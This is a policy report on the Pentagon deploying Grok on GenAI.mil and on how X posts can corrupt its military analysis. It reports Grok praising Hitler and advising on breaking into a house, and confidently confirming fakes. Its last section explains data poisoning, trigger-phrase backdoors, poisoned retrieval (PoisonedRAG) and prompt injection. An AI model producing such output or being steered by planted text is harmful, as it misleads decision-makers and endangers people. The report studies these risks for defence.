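1. Posts from X reach the model's answers.
2. Posts about unfolding events are often false, and Grok repeats them.
3. Outsiders can plant posts to steer Grok.
4. The owner of both X and Grok can tilt the answers.
5. Personnel will rely on the answers, and checks will miss the errors.

Therefore, military analysis will suffer, and so will the decisions that commanders take on the strength of it.

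The conclusion depends on the first and last premises and on at least one of the middle three, each of which gives a source of error. If no post ever reaches an answer, X cannot contaminate it. If readers catch the errors, they lose some time, but the analysis is not contaminated.

Ordinary false posts would therefore be enough to contaminate analysis, without a foreign agent or interference by X's owner. Planted posts would strengthen the argument because an adversary can choose the subject and the timing, such as a false report about a bridge on the morning that troops need to cross it, while accidental errors appear wherever people on X happen to be excited. The owner could bias many answers in the same direction, and might leave no false post for an analyst to find. Because xAI writes Grok's instructions, this concern would remain even if the Pentagon never connected GenAI.mil to X, but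 it would then be about Grok rather than X's data.

A rough calculation shows how the steps combine. Suppose staff ask Grok 10,000 questions a day about current events, a fifth of the answers draw on X, one in 20 of those repeats a false post, and readers miss three in ten of these errors. Then 30 false claims from X get through each day (10,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3). These figures are invented, but halving any of them would halve the result, and if Grok couldn't draw on X at all, the result would be zero. Most of the 30 would end up in documents that change nothing. How much the others matter depends on who reads them, so an average could hide one disastrous error.

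The argument also depends on how X posts reach Grok. The claim about unfolding events only makes sense if Grok gets fresh posts. Warren's September 2025 version needs a different second premise, that enough of the posts xAI used in training were false or slanted to shift the model's output. The resulting errors would be lasting biases about countries, people or past wars, which an analyst may find harder to spot than a false report of an explosion.

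Finally, the conclusion that analysis will "suffer" depends on a comparison critics rarely make, between analysis done with Grok and analysis done without it. Without Grok, some staff would look at X themselves, in a hurry, and believe a widely viewed post. If Grok repeats false posts less often than they would, it could improve their work even if all five premises are true. If Grok instead brings X to people who would never have opened it, or makes a rumour sound like a finding, the analysis gets worse.

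### What the Pentagon has replied

The Pentagon has not publicly answered this argument. Its replies to critics of Grok have been general, and some came before this criticism was made.

Hegseth's definition of responsible AI as "objectively truthful" comes closest to an answer. Testing Grok against that standard and publishing the results would directly address the worry about false posts. But truthfulness is hard to test while events are unfolding, because nobody knows the truth yet and the best answer is often that the cause is unclear. Grok had also already fallen short of a very similar standard. According to Public Citizen's October letter, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that examples of Grok's antisemitic answers "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate".

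In the same speech Hegseth said he expected "rapid iterations with failure accelerating the learning curve" in the department's main AI projects, according to an extract in beSpacific's *Pentagon integrating Grok into military systems*. That is a sensible way to improve software whose failures are obvious, but it works less well for intelligence, because an analyst who has accepted a false claim may never discover the error, so nobody can learn from it.

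When the Journal reported the officials' doubts in February, Pentagon spokesman Parnell called xAI one of America's "national champion" AI companies in a statement that did not address those doubts. xAI did not respond to the newspaper.

The department has said almost nothing in public about the letters. When reporters asked in September 2025 whether Hegseth would reply to Warren, a spokesperson said that "the department responds directly to the author", according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI* (2025). The department may have replied privately, but no reply appears to be public. In July 2026, Warren complained about the secrecy of the classified agreements and noted that Congress had already asked for the details.

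OMB issued new rules in December 2025 on buying trustworthy and unbiased AI. Hickok (2026) writes in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that these rules let companies evaluate their own products and barely affect existing contracts. Her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, signed the coalition's letters, so she is not a neutral observer.

At the launch in August, an unnamed official told Vincent that a "diverse suite of AI capabilities" would help personnel act with confidence, and that the department wanted to avoid depending on one supplier. That reply has some merit, because a user who doubts Grok's account of an explosion can put the same question to Gemini. The check is useful if the two models rely on different sources, but much less useful once news sites have repeated the false post behind Grok's account.

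The strongest official defence of Grok is Cameron Stanley's sworn statement of June 2026, which credited the model with "greatly increased operational efficiency" in the war with Iran. *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026) quotes his list of other uses, including military planning, predicting supply needs, and "report synthesis and generation". Stanley was describing speed and usefulness, which don't guarantee accuracy. His list also supports the critics' case, because it shows that the Pentagon wants Grok to summarise reports and support planning, where a false claim could do harm.

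Officials have found Grok useful in war games because it is good at imitating an adversary, according to the Journal's sources. Its faults may matter less there because the players already know that the enemy is made up.

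## What X offers military analysts

People who see something happen often post about it on X before any official or reporter does. US intelligence agencies were using X posts for this reason a decade before Grok reached GenAI.mil.

### Open-source intelligence

*The INT of First Resort* (2024) is the strategy for public sources from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the 18 US intelligence organisations. It defines open-source intelligence as intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that meets a specific need. A post becomes intelligence only when an analyst has checked it and used it to answer a question. Under the strategy, agencies should also avoid using their most sensitive methods to collect facts they could find in public. For example, if posts can show that a grain terminal is on fire, an agency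 can use its satellite to observe something else.

Witnesses post early on social media, as the dock worker did at the invented Port Selka. Analysts can often locate a witness's pictures by comparing the buildings, roads and skyline with satellite images until only one place fits. They could use the same method to prove that the missile video came from another city. Governments and armed groups make announcements on X, and even a false one is good evidence of what its author wants people to believe. Residents also post in their own languages from places where no foreign reporter lives.

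The best-documented success is an early alert about the Brussels bombing of 22 March 2016. Dataminr, a New York company that scans public posts for breaking news, alerted its clients ten minutes before the media had the story, according to Naked Security's *Twitter bans US spying agencies from terrorism early alert service* (2016). US intelligence agencies were also getting the alerts and had quickly been told of the Paris attacks of November 2015, according to ABA Journal's *Twitter reportedly bars US intelligence agencies from service that mines posts*. For civilian uses, X says its data saved lives during floods in Jakarta and helps the US Geological Survey track earthquakes.

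A ten-minute lead over the media is enough time to close the gates of a base or start checking that staff are safe. But the alert came after the first bomb, so it reported the attack rather than predicting it, and the Belgian police may already have known. Earthquakes are an easy case because few people have a reason to invent one and seismometers can confirm whether one happened. A fair test would also count false alarms, which companies that sell alerts have little reason to advertise.

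### Dataminr and the Marines

Dataminr buys X's "firehose", the complete stream of public posts, and can search all of it for its clients, as The Intercept (2025) reported. The company claims in its marketing that 30,000 people working around the clock could process only 1% of the data it takes in each day.

The Pentagon has paid for this for years. In April 2020 the Air Force awarded Dataminr a contract worth up to $258.6 million, according to Edwards (2020). In 2026 the company won another, worth $318 million and running to June 2031, for "situational awareness, force protection, and indications and warnings on global events", DefenseScoop reported. Dataminr's chief executive, Ted Bailey, told Breaking Defense (2026) that these uses are "staples of what a military does". The 2026 contract covers every military service and combatant command, according to Intelligence Community News' *Dataminr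 launches First Alert Advanced*.

The Pentagon was already buying a similar service from Dataminr when it promised GenAI.mil users "real-time global insights" from X. Grok would let anyone with a login ask follow-up questions in plain English. A false post could reach a headquarters through Dataminr even without Grok, so any harm Grok does would add to a risk the Pentagon already accepts.

In May 2016 Twitter, as X was then called, barred US intelligence agencies from Dataminr's alerts, Mount (2016) reported in *Twitter Has Cut Off Real-Time Alerts to U.S. Spy Agencies*. According to Business Insider's *Twitter is banning US spy agencies from using a service*, Twitter owned about 5% of Dataminr and worried about the "optics" of the agencies' access, but accepted that officials could read public accounts like any other user. Twitter said it had never let anyone sell its data to governments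 for surveillance, according to InformationWeek's *Twitter Blocks US Spy Agencies' Access To Dataminr*.

Walsh (2016) reported in *Twitter Blocks U.S. Intelligence Agencies from Dataminr* that John C. Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, called it "hypocritical" to sell the data to companies but not to the government. Inglis had a point, since a private company could now hear of a bombing before a counterterrorism analyst did. Dataminr kept its access to the firehose after Musk bought Twitter in 2022. Emails between Dataminr and the US Secret Service, which The Intercept (2024) obtained, show that X still profited from the sale of its users' posts to the government.

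Intelligence analysts used other generative AI tools for this work before they used Grok. The CIA built a ChatGPT-like tool that digests open-source material and points analysts to the most important items, according to The Record. *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* (O'Donnell, 2025) describes a later trial by the Marines at sea. For much of 2024, about 2,500 members of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit sailed the Pacific on three ships. The marines who sort foreign intelligence and warn their superiors of local threats first used generative AI for those tasks on this deployment, according to OODA Loop's summary of the article.

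According to Vannevar Labs (2025), which makes the tool, Captain Kristin Enzenauer said that it filtered foreign media for mentions of the unit and summarised them, and that the staff presented the results to commanders "probably biweekly". That schedule leaves time to check the summaries, but an officer asking about an explosion that happened half an hour ago does not have that time.

Heidy Khlaaf argued in comments published by the AI Now Institute that when a model draws on thousands of data points, a person cannot sift through them all to check whether its output is wrong. The objection is strong for a conclusion such as "foreign opinion is turning against the unit", which depends on the whole collection, but much weaker for a claim that rests on one article, which the reader can open and check.

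### X's rules for government users

X still restricts what governments may do with its data. Its developer agreement, updated in October 2025, forbids customers from using posts for "gathering intelligence" unless X approves in writing (X, 2025). Anyone supplying posts to a government body must have X's Enterprise plan and tell X who the users are and why they want the posts. The agreement also forbids supplying posts to any government user "whose primary function or mission includes conducting surveillance or gathering intelligence".

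These terms are hard to reconcile with a contract to give the whole US military "indications and warnings". X may have approved Dataminr's service in writing or agreed to separate terms. According to Silicon UK, X has also previously argued that Dataminr's alerts to police are not surveillance, because users made the posts public.

The agreement is written for outside developers, and SpaceX, which owns both Grok and X, can presumably give itself permission. X already bans the use of its posts to train large AI models "with the exception of Grok". If the standard terms did apply to Grok on GenAI.mil, a supply officer could search X but the intelligence agencies could not, even though their analysts are trained to judge what they find there.

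### How analysts grade a post

Trained analysts rate a source and its claim separately. Many NATO forces use a two-part code for this. A letter from A (reliable) to F (cannot be judged) rates the source, based on its record and its access to the facts. A number from 1 (confirmed by independent sources) to 6 (cannot be judged) rates the claim. An honest witness can be mistaken and a habitual liar can tell the truth, so neither rating settles the other. An analyst might grade the five posts about Port Selka like this:

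| Post | Claim | Source | Claim's grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, anonymous war-news account | a missile hit a fuel depot | F | 4, doubtful | the fire service puts the fire elsewhere, and the video may be old |
| B, news aggregator | there was a missile strike | C, fairly reliable | 4, doubtful | no evidence beyond post A |
| C, stranger's reply | the video is old | F | 3, possibly true | nobody has found the original video yet |
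| D, dock worker | the grain silo exploded | F | 2, probably true | fits the fire service's location |
| E, fire service | there is a fire at the grain terminal | B, usually reliable | 2, probably true | an unknown witness reports the same place |

The aggregator has a better record than the anonymous account, but it added no evidence, so the missile claim stays at 4. An analyst who mistook post B for independent confirmation might raise the claim to 1.

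ODNI's rules require much the same information in words, though they do not require this code. *Analytic Standards* (Directive 203, 2015) requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including possible deception and bias, to separate facts from their own judgements, and to consider other explanations. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) lists a tweet as one kind of source. Analysts must cite the most original source available, which at Port Selka means post A and not post B, and give the date of posting.

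Because online material can change or vanish, Directive 206 also requires agencies to keep a record of it for at least a year. But X's developer agreement requires customers to make all reasonable efforts to delete posts that have disappeared from X, unless the law forbids deletion and X gives written permission. An agency that relied on a post its author later removed might need that exception to keep its record of the post.

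In December 2024, ODNI issued a more detailed standard for open sources, numbered 206-01. Under it, analysts must state whether a source is credible, and agencies must limit the sharing of "unevaluated" material, according to Federal News Network. Analysts who cite AI must also give enough detail for readers to judge what the tool contributed. Pangea Research explains that this is because a different model version or prompt can produce a different summary. When a company passes on someone else's data, the citation should name the original source and any changes made to the data, so a claim that Grok repeats from a dock worker should not be cited to Grok alone.

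These rules apply to intelligence organisations, including the Pentagon's own, but not to most people on GenAI.mil. Directive 206 is narrower still and covers only those organisations' formal analysis. A supply officer who pastes Grok's account of the explosion into an email has no duty to grade anything. ODNI's *Policies* page describes the rules as under review, so they may also change.

### What a chatbot's summary keeps

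An ordinary summary, such as "Multiple accounts report a missile strike", leaves out most of what someone needs to grade the claim. It can also present an anonymous rumour and a fire service's statement in the same way. The reader can then judge only whether Grok is usually right, which is a poor guide to whether a particular claim is true.

Even a one-line alert can show how old a report is and roughly where it came from. Dataminr (2024) published a sample alert with a single sentence reporting that the director of the Army National Guard has paused flights after two helicopter crashes. The alert includes the time, 11:17 on 27 February 2024, and the label "Local News". These details are not enough for a full grade.

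Grok could keep more than that if its makers or users asked it to. If it linked to the posts, an analyst could open and grade them. A user could also ask for a table of claims instead of a paragraph, showing who made each claim, when, and who made it first. A model might do parts of this better than a hurried officer, since it can read the fire service's post in the local language and get through a long thread in seconds. ODNI expects generative AI to help analysts by summarising and finding patterns in large amounts of text, but warns of inaccuracies and invented material.

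Confirming a claim is harder. Dataminr says its newest product, First Alert Advanced, provides "agentic corroboration", meaning that AI agents look for other evidence of an event. This is valuable only if the agents can distinguish independent accounts from copies of the same rumour, and the company's description is not evidence that they can. A model also cannot determine from a post alone whether the dock worker was really at the gate, so somebody has to find a picture taken there or telephone the port.

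Some also argue that full grading is no longer practical. The US system was designed for a world of scarce and secret information, according to an article in The Cipher Brief, which warns that the system's standards could become a bureaucratic performance. By 2023, one agency alone was taking in 70,000 new data points a second, too many to grade by hand. But analysts need to grade only the material they rely on, and an analyst may search millions of posts and base a conclusion on three. The missile story at Port Selka rests on one video, and a few minutes spent checking it would be enough to cast serious doubt on the story.

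### Would a ban leave analysts slower?

One reply to the critics is that without X, American analysts would be slower than their adversaries, who are investing in AI. *Artificial Eyes*, a study by Haver (2025) for the security company Recorded Future, found that China's military had designed generative AI tools to make intelligence work faster, cheaper and more accurate. Recorded Future also reports that a Chinese defence contractor claims to have supplied a model for open-source intelligence built on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model.

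This is a good argument against banning analysts from X. A ban would also fit badly with Directive 203, which requires analysis to be timely and to draw on all relevant information available. But the argument only weakly supports giving Grok live search on GenAI.mil. Without that feature, commands would still have Dataminr, and analysts could still read X themselves where their network and X's terms allowed it. Staff with no other source of alerts would lose the most, and few of them have been trained to assess a post's reliability.

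Speed is also less useful when the first report is wrong, as it was at Port Selka. China's analysts face the same problem, and Haver warns that fabricated content could degrade the open sources they depend on too.

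## False and extreme posts that reach Grok without anyone planning it

On 8 July 2025 the public version of Grok, which replies to people on X when they tag it, spent hours praising Hitler and endorsing antisemitic conspiracy theories. It called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed advice on breaking into an X user's house. xAI said the bot had been copying the posts around it. The incident is the most direct evidence that ordinary bad posts can change what Grok writes, with no foreign agent involved.

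### xAI's account of July 2025

xAI apologised on Grok's X account late that Friday, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The statement, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes at length, blamed an update to software that runs "upstream" of the bot and is separate from the language model. The update was live for 16 hours. It revived old code that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

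Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, gave more detail in an August letter to members of Congress, which the news site Jewish Insider obtained. According to Lim, the update, made the day before the outburst, reactivated retired instructions for Grok to be blunt even if people found it politically incorrect, and to match the user's tone. As a result, Grok mirrored the language and views of the posts it was answering. Lim called this "a bug, plain and simple". She wrote that xAI had not changed the model or its training data, and that other services using the same model were unaffected.

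If Lim is right, the posts reached Grok because it reads the thread it is replying to, and a few lines of instructions determined how far it went along with the posts. A search on GenAI.mil that fetched a thread would expose the model to posts in much the same way. The Pentagon would therefore need to test Grok with the government version's own instructions, and repeat the test whenever those instructions changed.

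xAI had an obvious interest in this explanation. A bug in one bot is easier to fix than a fault in the model, and the company announced its Pentagon contract six days after the outburst. There is also a rival cause, the line about politically incorrect claims that xAI had added to Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported. That line is so close to the retired instructions that outsiders can't easily separate the two. The timing slightly favours xAI, since the outburst followed the later change.

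Afterwards xAI removed the old code and reworked the system around it. Lim wrote that the company had also added tests before each release and published data about the bot for outsiders to examine. During the episode, the bot was presumably still running on an older model, because Musk announced Grok 4 the following day.

### One fake airport, 312 answers

Three weeks before the outburst, Israel and Iran had gone to war, and users had asked Grok which pictures on X were real. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, a study by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates disinformation, collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June 2025. Using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the researchers identified nearly 130,000 as being about the conflict. Almost half of those dealt with misinformation or checking a claim.

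They looked most closely at an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport in Tel Aviv, which reached 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a correction appeared on the post, 31% of the replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% accepted the damage but placed it at a different airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. It also placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and cited captions that were not in the video to support some of these answers.

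Accurate news reports did not always help Grok identify fakes. When users asked about another fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok said it was real and cited CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports were incomplete, and presumably established only that Iran had struck the city. This weakens the argument that newer models are safer because they check more sources, since more reports of a real attack are not evidence that a particular video shows it.

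Grok also described an account called Daily Iran Military as the official account of Iran's military in one reply and as unofficial in another. A model that mistakes an unofficial account for an official one may give an imitator's posts as much weight as those of a real fire service.

Grok could also be cautious, as it was with a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. The rumour drew more than four million views, and Grok consistently answered in over 170 replies that it could not verify the claim.

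The 31% is the error rate for one convincing fake. DFRLab did not mark all 130,000 replies right or wrong, so the study does not provide an overall error rate. DFRLab also studied only the public bot and did not name the model, which must have been older than Grok 4.

### The war on Iran in 2026

The war that began on 28 February 2026 gave Grok far more to get wrong. AFP's *'Narrative war'* (2026) reported that within days fact-checkers were finding recycled images, video game clips passed off as missile strikes and AI-generated combat scenes. X had its busiest day ever on 2 March, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. Some false posts come from state-run campaigns. But X also pays some users according to the views, likes and shares their posts attract, so someone with no stake in the war can earn money from a dramatic fake.

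ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) collects Grok's errors from the first month of the war. ASL19 is the organisation behind Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service. The report's most serious example concerns the missile that hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day. When users asked about footage from the school, Grok replied that it showed a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. Grok also said that pictures of the victims' graves came from Jakarta, then gave other users a different explanation.

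Grok's answers could also depend on the language of the question. When asked in English about an AI-generated video of a barrage of missiles falling, Grok described it as real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date, but when asked in Arabic, it linked the video to Gaza. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words in the question. He advised asking it only to describe what is visible, and never whether the image is real.

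The Minab error was the reverse of the airport error, because Grok dismissed real evidence. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that posts claiming the footage came from old attacks in Pakistan or Afghanistan were spreading at the time. Grok may have repeated those posts, or it may have made the mistake itself and given the posters something to quote. Either would be dangerous for military staff trying to find out whether a strike had killed civilians.

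Yet Grok also gave correct answers about Minab. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings. Grok mentioned Factnameh three times on the day before the war, 147 times on the first day and 214 times on the second. By the ceasefire on 8 April, the total was 560, in 17 languages. Grok most likely gave both right and wrong answers because it found a professional fact-check in some searches and missed it in others.

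Neither of ASL19's reviews gives an error rate or the version of Grok. ASL19 selected failures for the first review. For the second, it selected replies that mention its own service but did not grade them all.

### Grok 4 against other chatbots

Grok 4 came second among six chatbots in a test of plain questions about the day's news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. Each question came from a BBC article published that day, in one of six languages. Grok 4 got 95.0% right, compared with 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, 93.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, 90.4% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 85.0% for GPT-5 and 69.0% for the older GPT-4o mini.

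The multiple-choice format raises every model's score, since a model can pick the most likely of five options. When the researchers removed the options in a one-day trial in April, Grok 4's score fell by 13 points. BBC articles are also easy to find online, and Grok may have had easier access to them than rivals that comply with the BBC's restrictions on automated copying.

Grok 4 relied on search more than any other model. On the 25 questions a day about the US and Canada, it averaged 0.8 errors with search and 12.2 without. Across all the models, over 70% of errors came from finding the wrong article or no useful article. When the models found the right article, they nearly always answered correctly.

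The researchers also added a false detail to some questions, such as the wrong organisation behind a statistic. Grok 4 still answered 70% of these correctly, the best of the four models in that test, while GPT-5 got 19%. But Grok detected the false detail only 59% of the time, compared with 80% for Gemini 3 Pro. So it sometimes gave the right answer without warning the user that the question contained an error.

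Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, got much worse results with a different kind of question. From February 2026, its reporters asked several chatbots about false claims just before publishing their own articles on them. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication. The table shows how many of those 33 entries include each model.

| Model | Entries with an error, of 33 |
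|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

Several of Grok's errors were about the war. It mistook a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia for one in Tel Aviv, and a fire in Glasgow for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. It also accepted fake images of an Iranian children's funeral and of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. After Full Fact published its findings, Grok corrected several of its mistakes but still described the human chain as real.

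These counts aren't error rates, because the list leaves out the questions the models got right. Full Fact also asked only about claims that had already misled people. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures, and Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date. X did not respond.

OpenAI's objection is reasonable, but military users could easily make the same mistake. xAI's search tool leaves out pictures by default, so an officer who pastes in a link and asks whether the picture is real might get a guess based on the caption.

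The two tests can both be right because Suzgun and colleagues asked for facts that a journalist had already established, while Full Fact asked before it had published its own check. Grok 4 is good at finding published answers but much less reliable on a picture that nobody has examined yet. It is weakest in the hours before news organisations catch up, which is when any information advantage from X would have to come.

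### How late Community Notes arrive

X's system for correcting false posts is called Community Notes. Volunteers write short corrections and rate one another's, and X displays those that enough raters find helpful. A note on the fake airport video was visible by 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it a minute later. Grok used the note 67 times to reject the video, although some replies still called the footage real.

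Most false posts never get a note. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Months later, 3.3% of them had a displayed note, and the share was only 7.0% among those Grok had judged false. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) likewise found little overlap between the posts people ask Grok about and those that receive notes.

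The notes that do appear are usually late. Of the 968 posts with a displayed note, only 55 had one before the first user asked Grok, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after that question. Grok typically replied in about a minute. If the officer asking about Port Selka at 14:30 were the first person to ask Grok about the missile video, a note with the median delay would appear at about 21:48. It is also unclear whether xAI's search tool returns a note along with the post it corrects.

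Notes don't help when people wrongly doubt a true post. Wack and Warren found that when Grok gave a clear verdict on a questioned post, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time. Perplexity's AI model agreed with about four in five of Grok's verdicts in a sample. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes vouching for posts in the study, but X displayed none of them because it shows only notes that call a post misleading. A note confirming the genuine footage from Minab therefore could not have appeared beneath it.

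The system may also be getting weaker. Volunteers wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok began answering questions on X, according to research described by Indicator, a publication about online deception. By early January 2026, AI programs were writing about 18% of the notes that raters found helpful. A note written by another AI can be right, but Grok's agreement with it is weaker confirmation than agreement with a note by a person who has checked the claim.

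Citations are easier to improve. The public bot linked to a source or named one in only 30.4% of the replies that Wack and Warren analysed, and 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches. When Suzgun and colleagues told Grok 4 to cite its sources, it gave at least one link in 88.1% of its answers. The tasks differed, but the instruction probably explains much of the gap. Whoever set up Grok for GenAI.mil could have included a similar instruction. However, among the six chatbots, those that cited sources more often were not reliably more accurate.

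### The public bot and the government version

A defender of the Pentagon's plan could object that most of this evidence concerns a bot that writes quick replies in public arguments. The government version has its own instructions, and may run a newer model and spend longer searching.

Some evidence supports this objection. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand compared Grok's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers on 100 posts from 2025. The public bot agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The versions of Grok that xAI sells to developers did better, and their agreement rate did not differ significantly from the professionals'. A later version of the paper, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts and found agreement rates of 57.9% for Grok 3 and 59.3% for the professionals.

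The government version is probably closer to the developers' versions than to the bot on X, so the 2025 results for the public bot may well overstate the risk. But Full Fact also tested a developers' version, with the newer Grok 4, and it still accepted fakes. Careful instructions can make Grok cite its sources and admit doubt, but it still won't have a fact-check to draw on if nobody has done one yet.

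No one appears to have published a test of the government version of Grok. The Pentagon could run one cheaply by repeating both experiments on GenAI.mil, using one set of questions drawn from the day's news and another about viral pictures that fact-checkers are still investigating. If that version has no access to X, the second set would show whether it responds that it can't verify the pictures.

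### Further training on junk posts

All of these tests concern posts that Grok reads while answering. Bad posts might also do damage earlier, during training, and one experiment on other models suggests how. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four small language models from the Llama and Qwen families on posts from 2021 to 2023.

The researchers defined junk in two ways. The first used popularity and length. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while the comparison posts had over 100 tokens and no such reactions. The second used content. GPT-4o mini sorted posts into high-quality ones and junk, which included conspiracy theories, clickbait and obvious misinformation, and human judges agreed with 76% of its labels. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens, a tiny amount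 compared with commercial training.

The researchers then gave each model the same short training in following instructions and tested it. These are the results for Llama 3 8B under the first definition, by the share of junk in the extra training data. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Test | Before | No junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions, reasoning step by step | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
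| Finding and using information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Compliance with harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |

Scores fell even without junk, so some of the decline came from the extra training itself. The fair comparison is between the model trained on no junk and the one trained on all junk, which scored about 15 points lower on the science questions and 19 points lower on the long texts. Its main failure was skipping steps in its reasoning or answering without reasoning at all.

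The damage was hard to repair. Xing and colleagues gave the model ten times as many examples of good instruction-following, nearly five times as much text as the junk, but it still scored 17.3 points below its original level on the science questions and 9 points below on the long texts. When the model criticised and revised its own answers, it skipped fewer steps but got even more questions wrong, because it missed its errors of fact and logic. Criticism from a stronger model helped with both problems.

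The result is less alarming for Grok for two reasons. Models trained on 20% junk scored almost the same as those trained on none, and posts from X may be a small part of what xAI trains on. Junk chosen by the second definition, which is closer to falsehood, also did less harm than junk chosen for popularity and brevity. On the science questions, the all-junk model scored 67.7, against 76.6 for the model trained on good posts, and replacing a fifth of the junk with good posts removed the difference.

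The experiment did not include Grok, which is presumably far larger than the models tested, and xAI may filter out posts like these. More importantly for military analysis, the tests measured reasoning, reading, safety and personality, but not whether a model would repeat the posts' claims as fact. A model could pass all of them and still give a false account of an old war that it had learned from X.

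## Posts planted to mislead the model

An adversary who wanted Grok to mislead Pentagon staff could plant text for xAI to train on, plant posts for Grok to find in a search, or hide an instruction to Grok in a post. Engineers call the first two methods data poisoning and the third prompt injection.

| Attack | What the adversary must control | How long it lasts | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
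| Poisoned training data | some of the text xAI collects, well in advance | until xAI retrains or corrects the model | filtering text before training; further training on clean text |
| Poisoned search results | posts that rank high enough for Grok to read | until someone removes the posts or genuine ones crowd them out | screening results; restricting accounts; comparing independent sources |
| Prompt injection | a single post that Grok reads | usually one answer, or longer if the user saves it | training the model to ignore such instructions; limiting what it can do |

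If Grok on GenAI.mil can't search X, planted posts could affect its answers only through its training data, unless users paste the posts into the chat themselves.

### Poisoned training data

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few planted documents can affect a large model that learns from billions of others. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared and to write normally otherwise.

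The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. Developers therefore can't rely on the size of their training data for protection.

The pattern also held at a later stage, when developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues planted examples that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when they increased the number of other training examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

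These results are less alarming for military analysis than they look. The trigger phrase was presumably rare in the clean text, so little of that text contradicted the poisoned documents. Everything true that people have written about a real port would contradict a false claim about it, and 250 documents might not be nearly enough to outweigh that. The poisoned documents also averaged 1,680 tokens, much longer than a typical post on X. Further training on clean text weakened one of the planted behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether any would survive the safety training that commercial models go through.

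The adversary also has to publish the text before xAI collects it, so planted posts are a poor way to lie about which bridge is open today. They would be better suited to creating a lasting slant, such as a false history of a disputed island.

Developers can remove suspect sources before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded known propaganda sites, including the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. But this method blocks whole web domains, and all posts on X share one domain. To keep X and remove the propaganda, a developer would have to judge accounts or individual posts, which is much harder.

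xAI has published little about how it does this. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes the training data only as publicly available data, data from third parties and data that xAI generated itself. It reports no test for data poisoning. It is also unclear whether GenAI.mil runs this version.

### Poisoned search results

Planting text for a model to look up is quicker than planting it in training data, because the model doesn't have to be retrained. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate this kind of attack systematically, in *PoisonedRAG*. They chose questions, picked a false answer for each, and wrote a handful of texts to support it. In one example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the false answer is Tim Cook.

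A planted text must resemble the question closely enough for the search to return it, and must then lead the model to the false answer. Zou and colleagues added five such texts per question to a database of 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the model gave the false answer to 97% of the questions. They needed to know the questions, but they had no access to the model, the search software or the other texts in the database.

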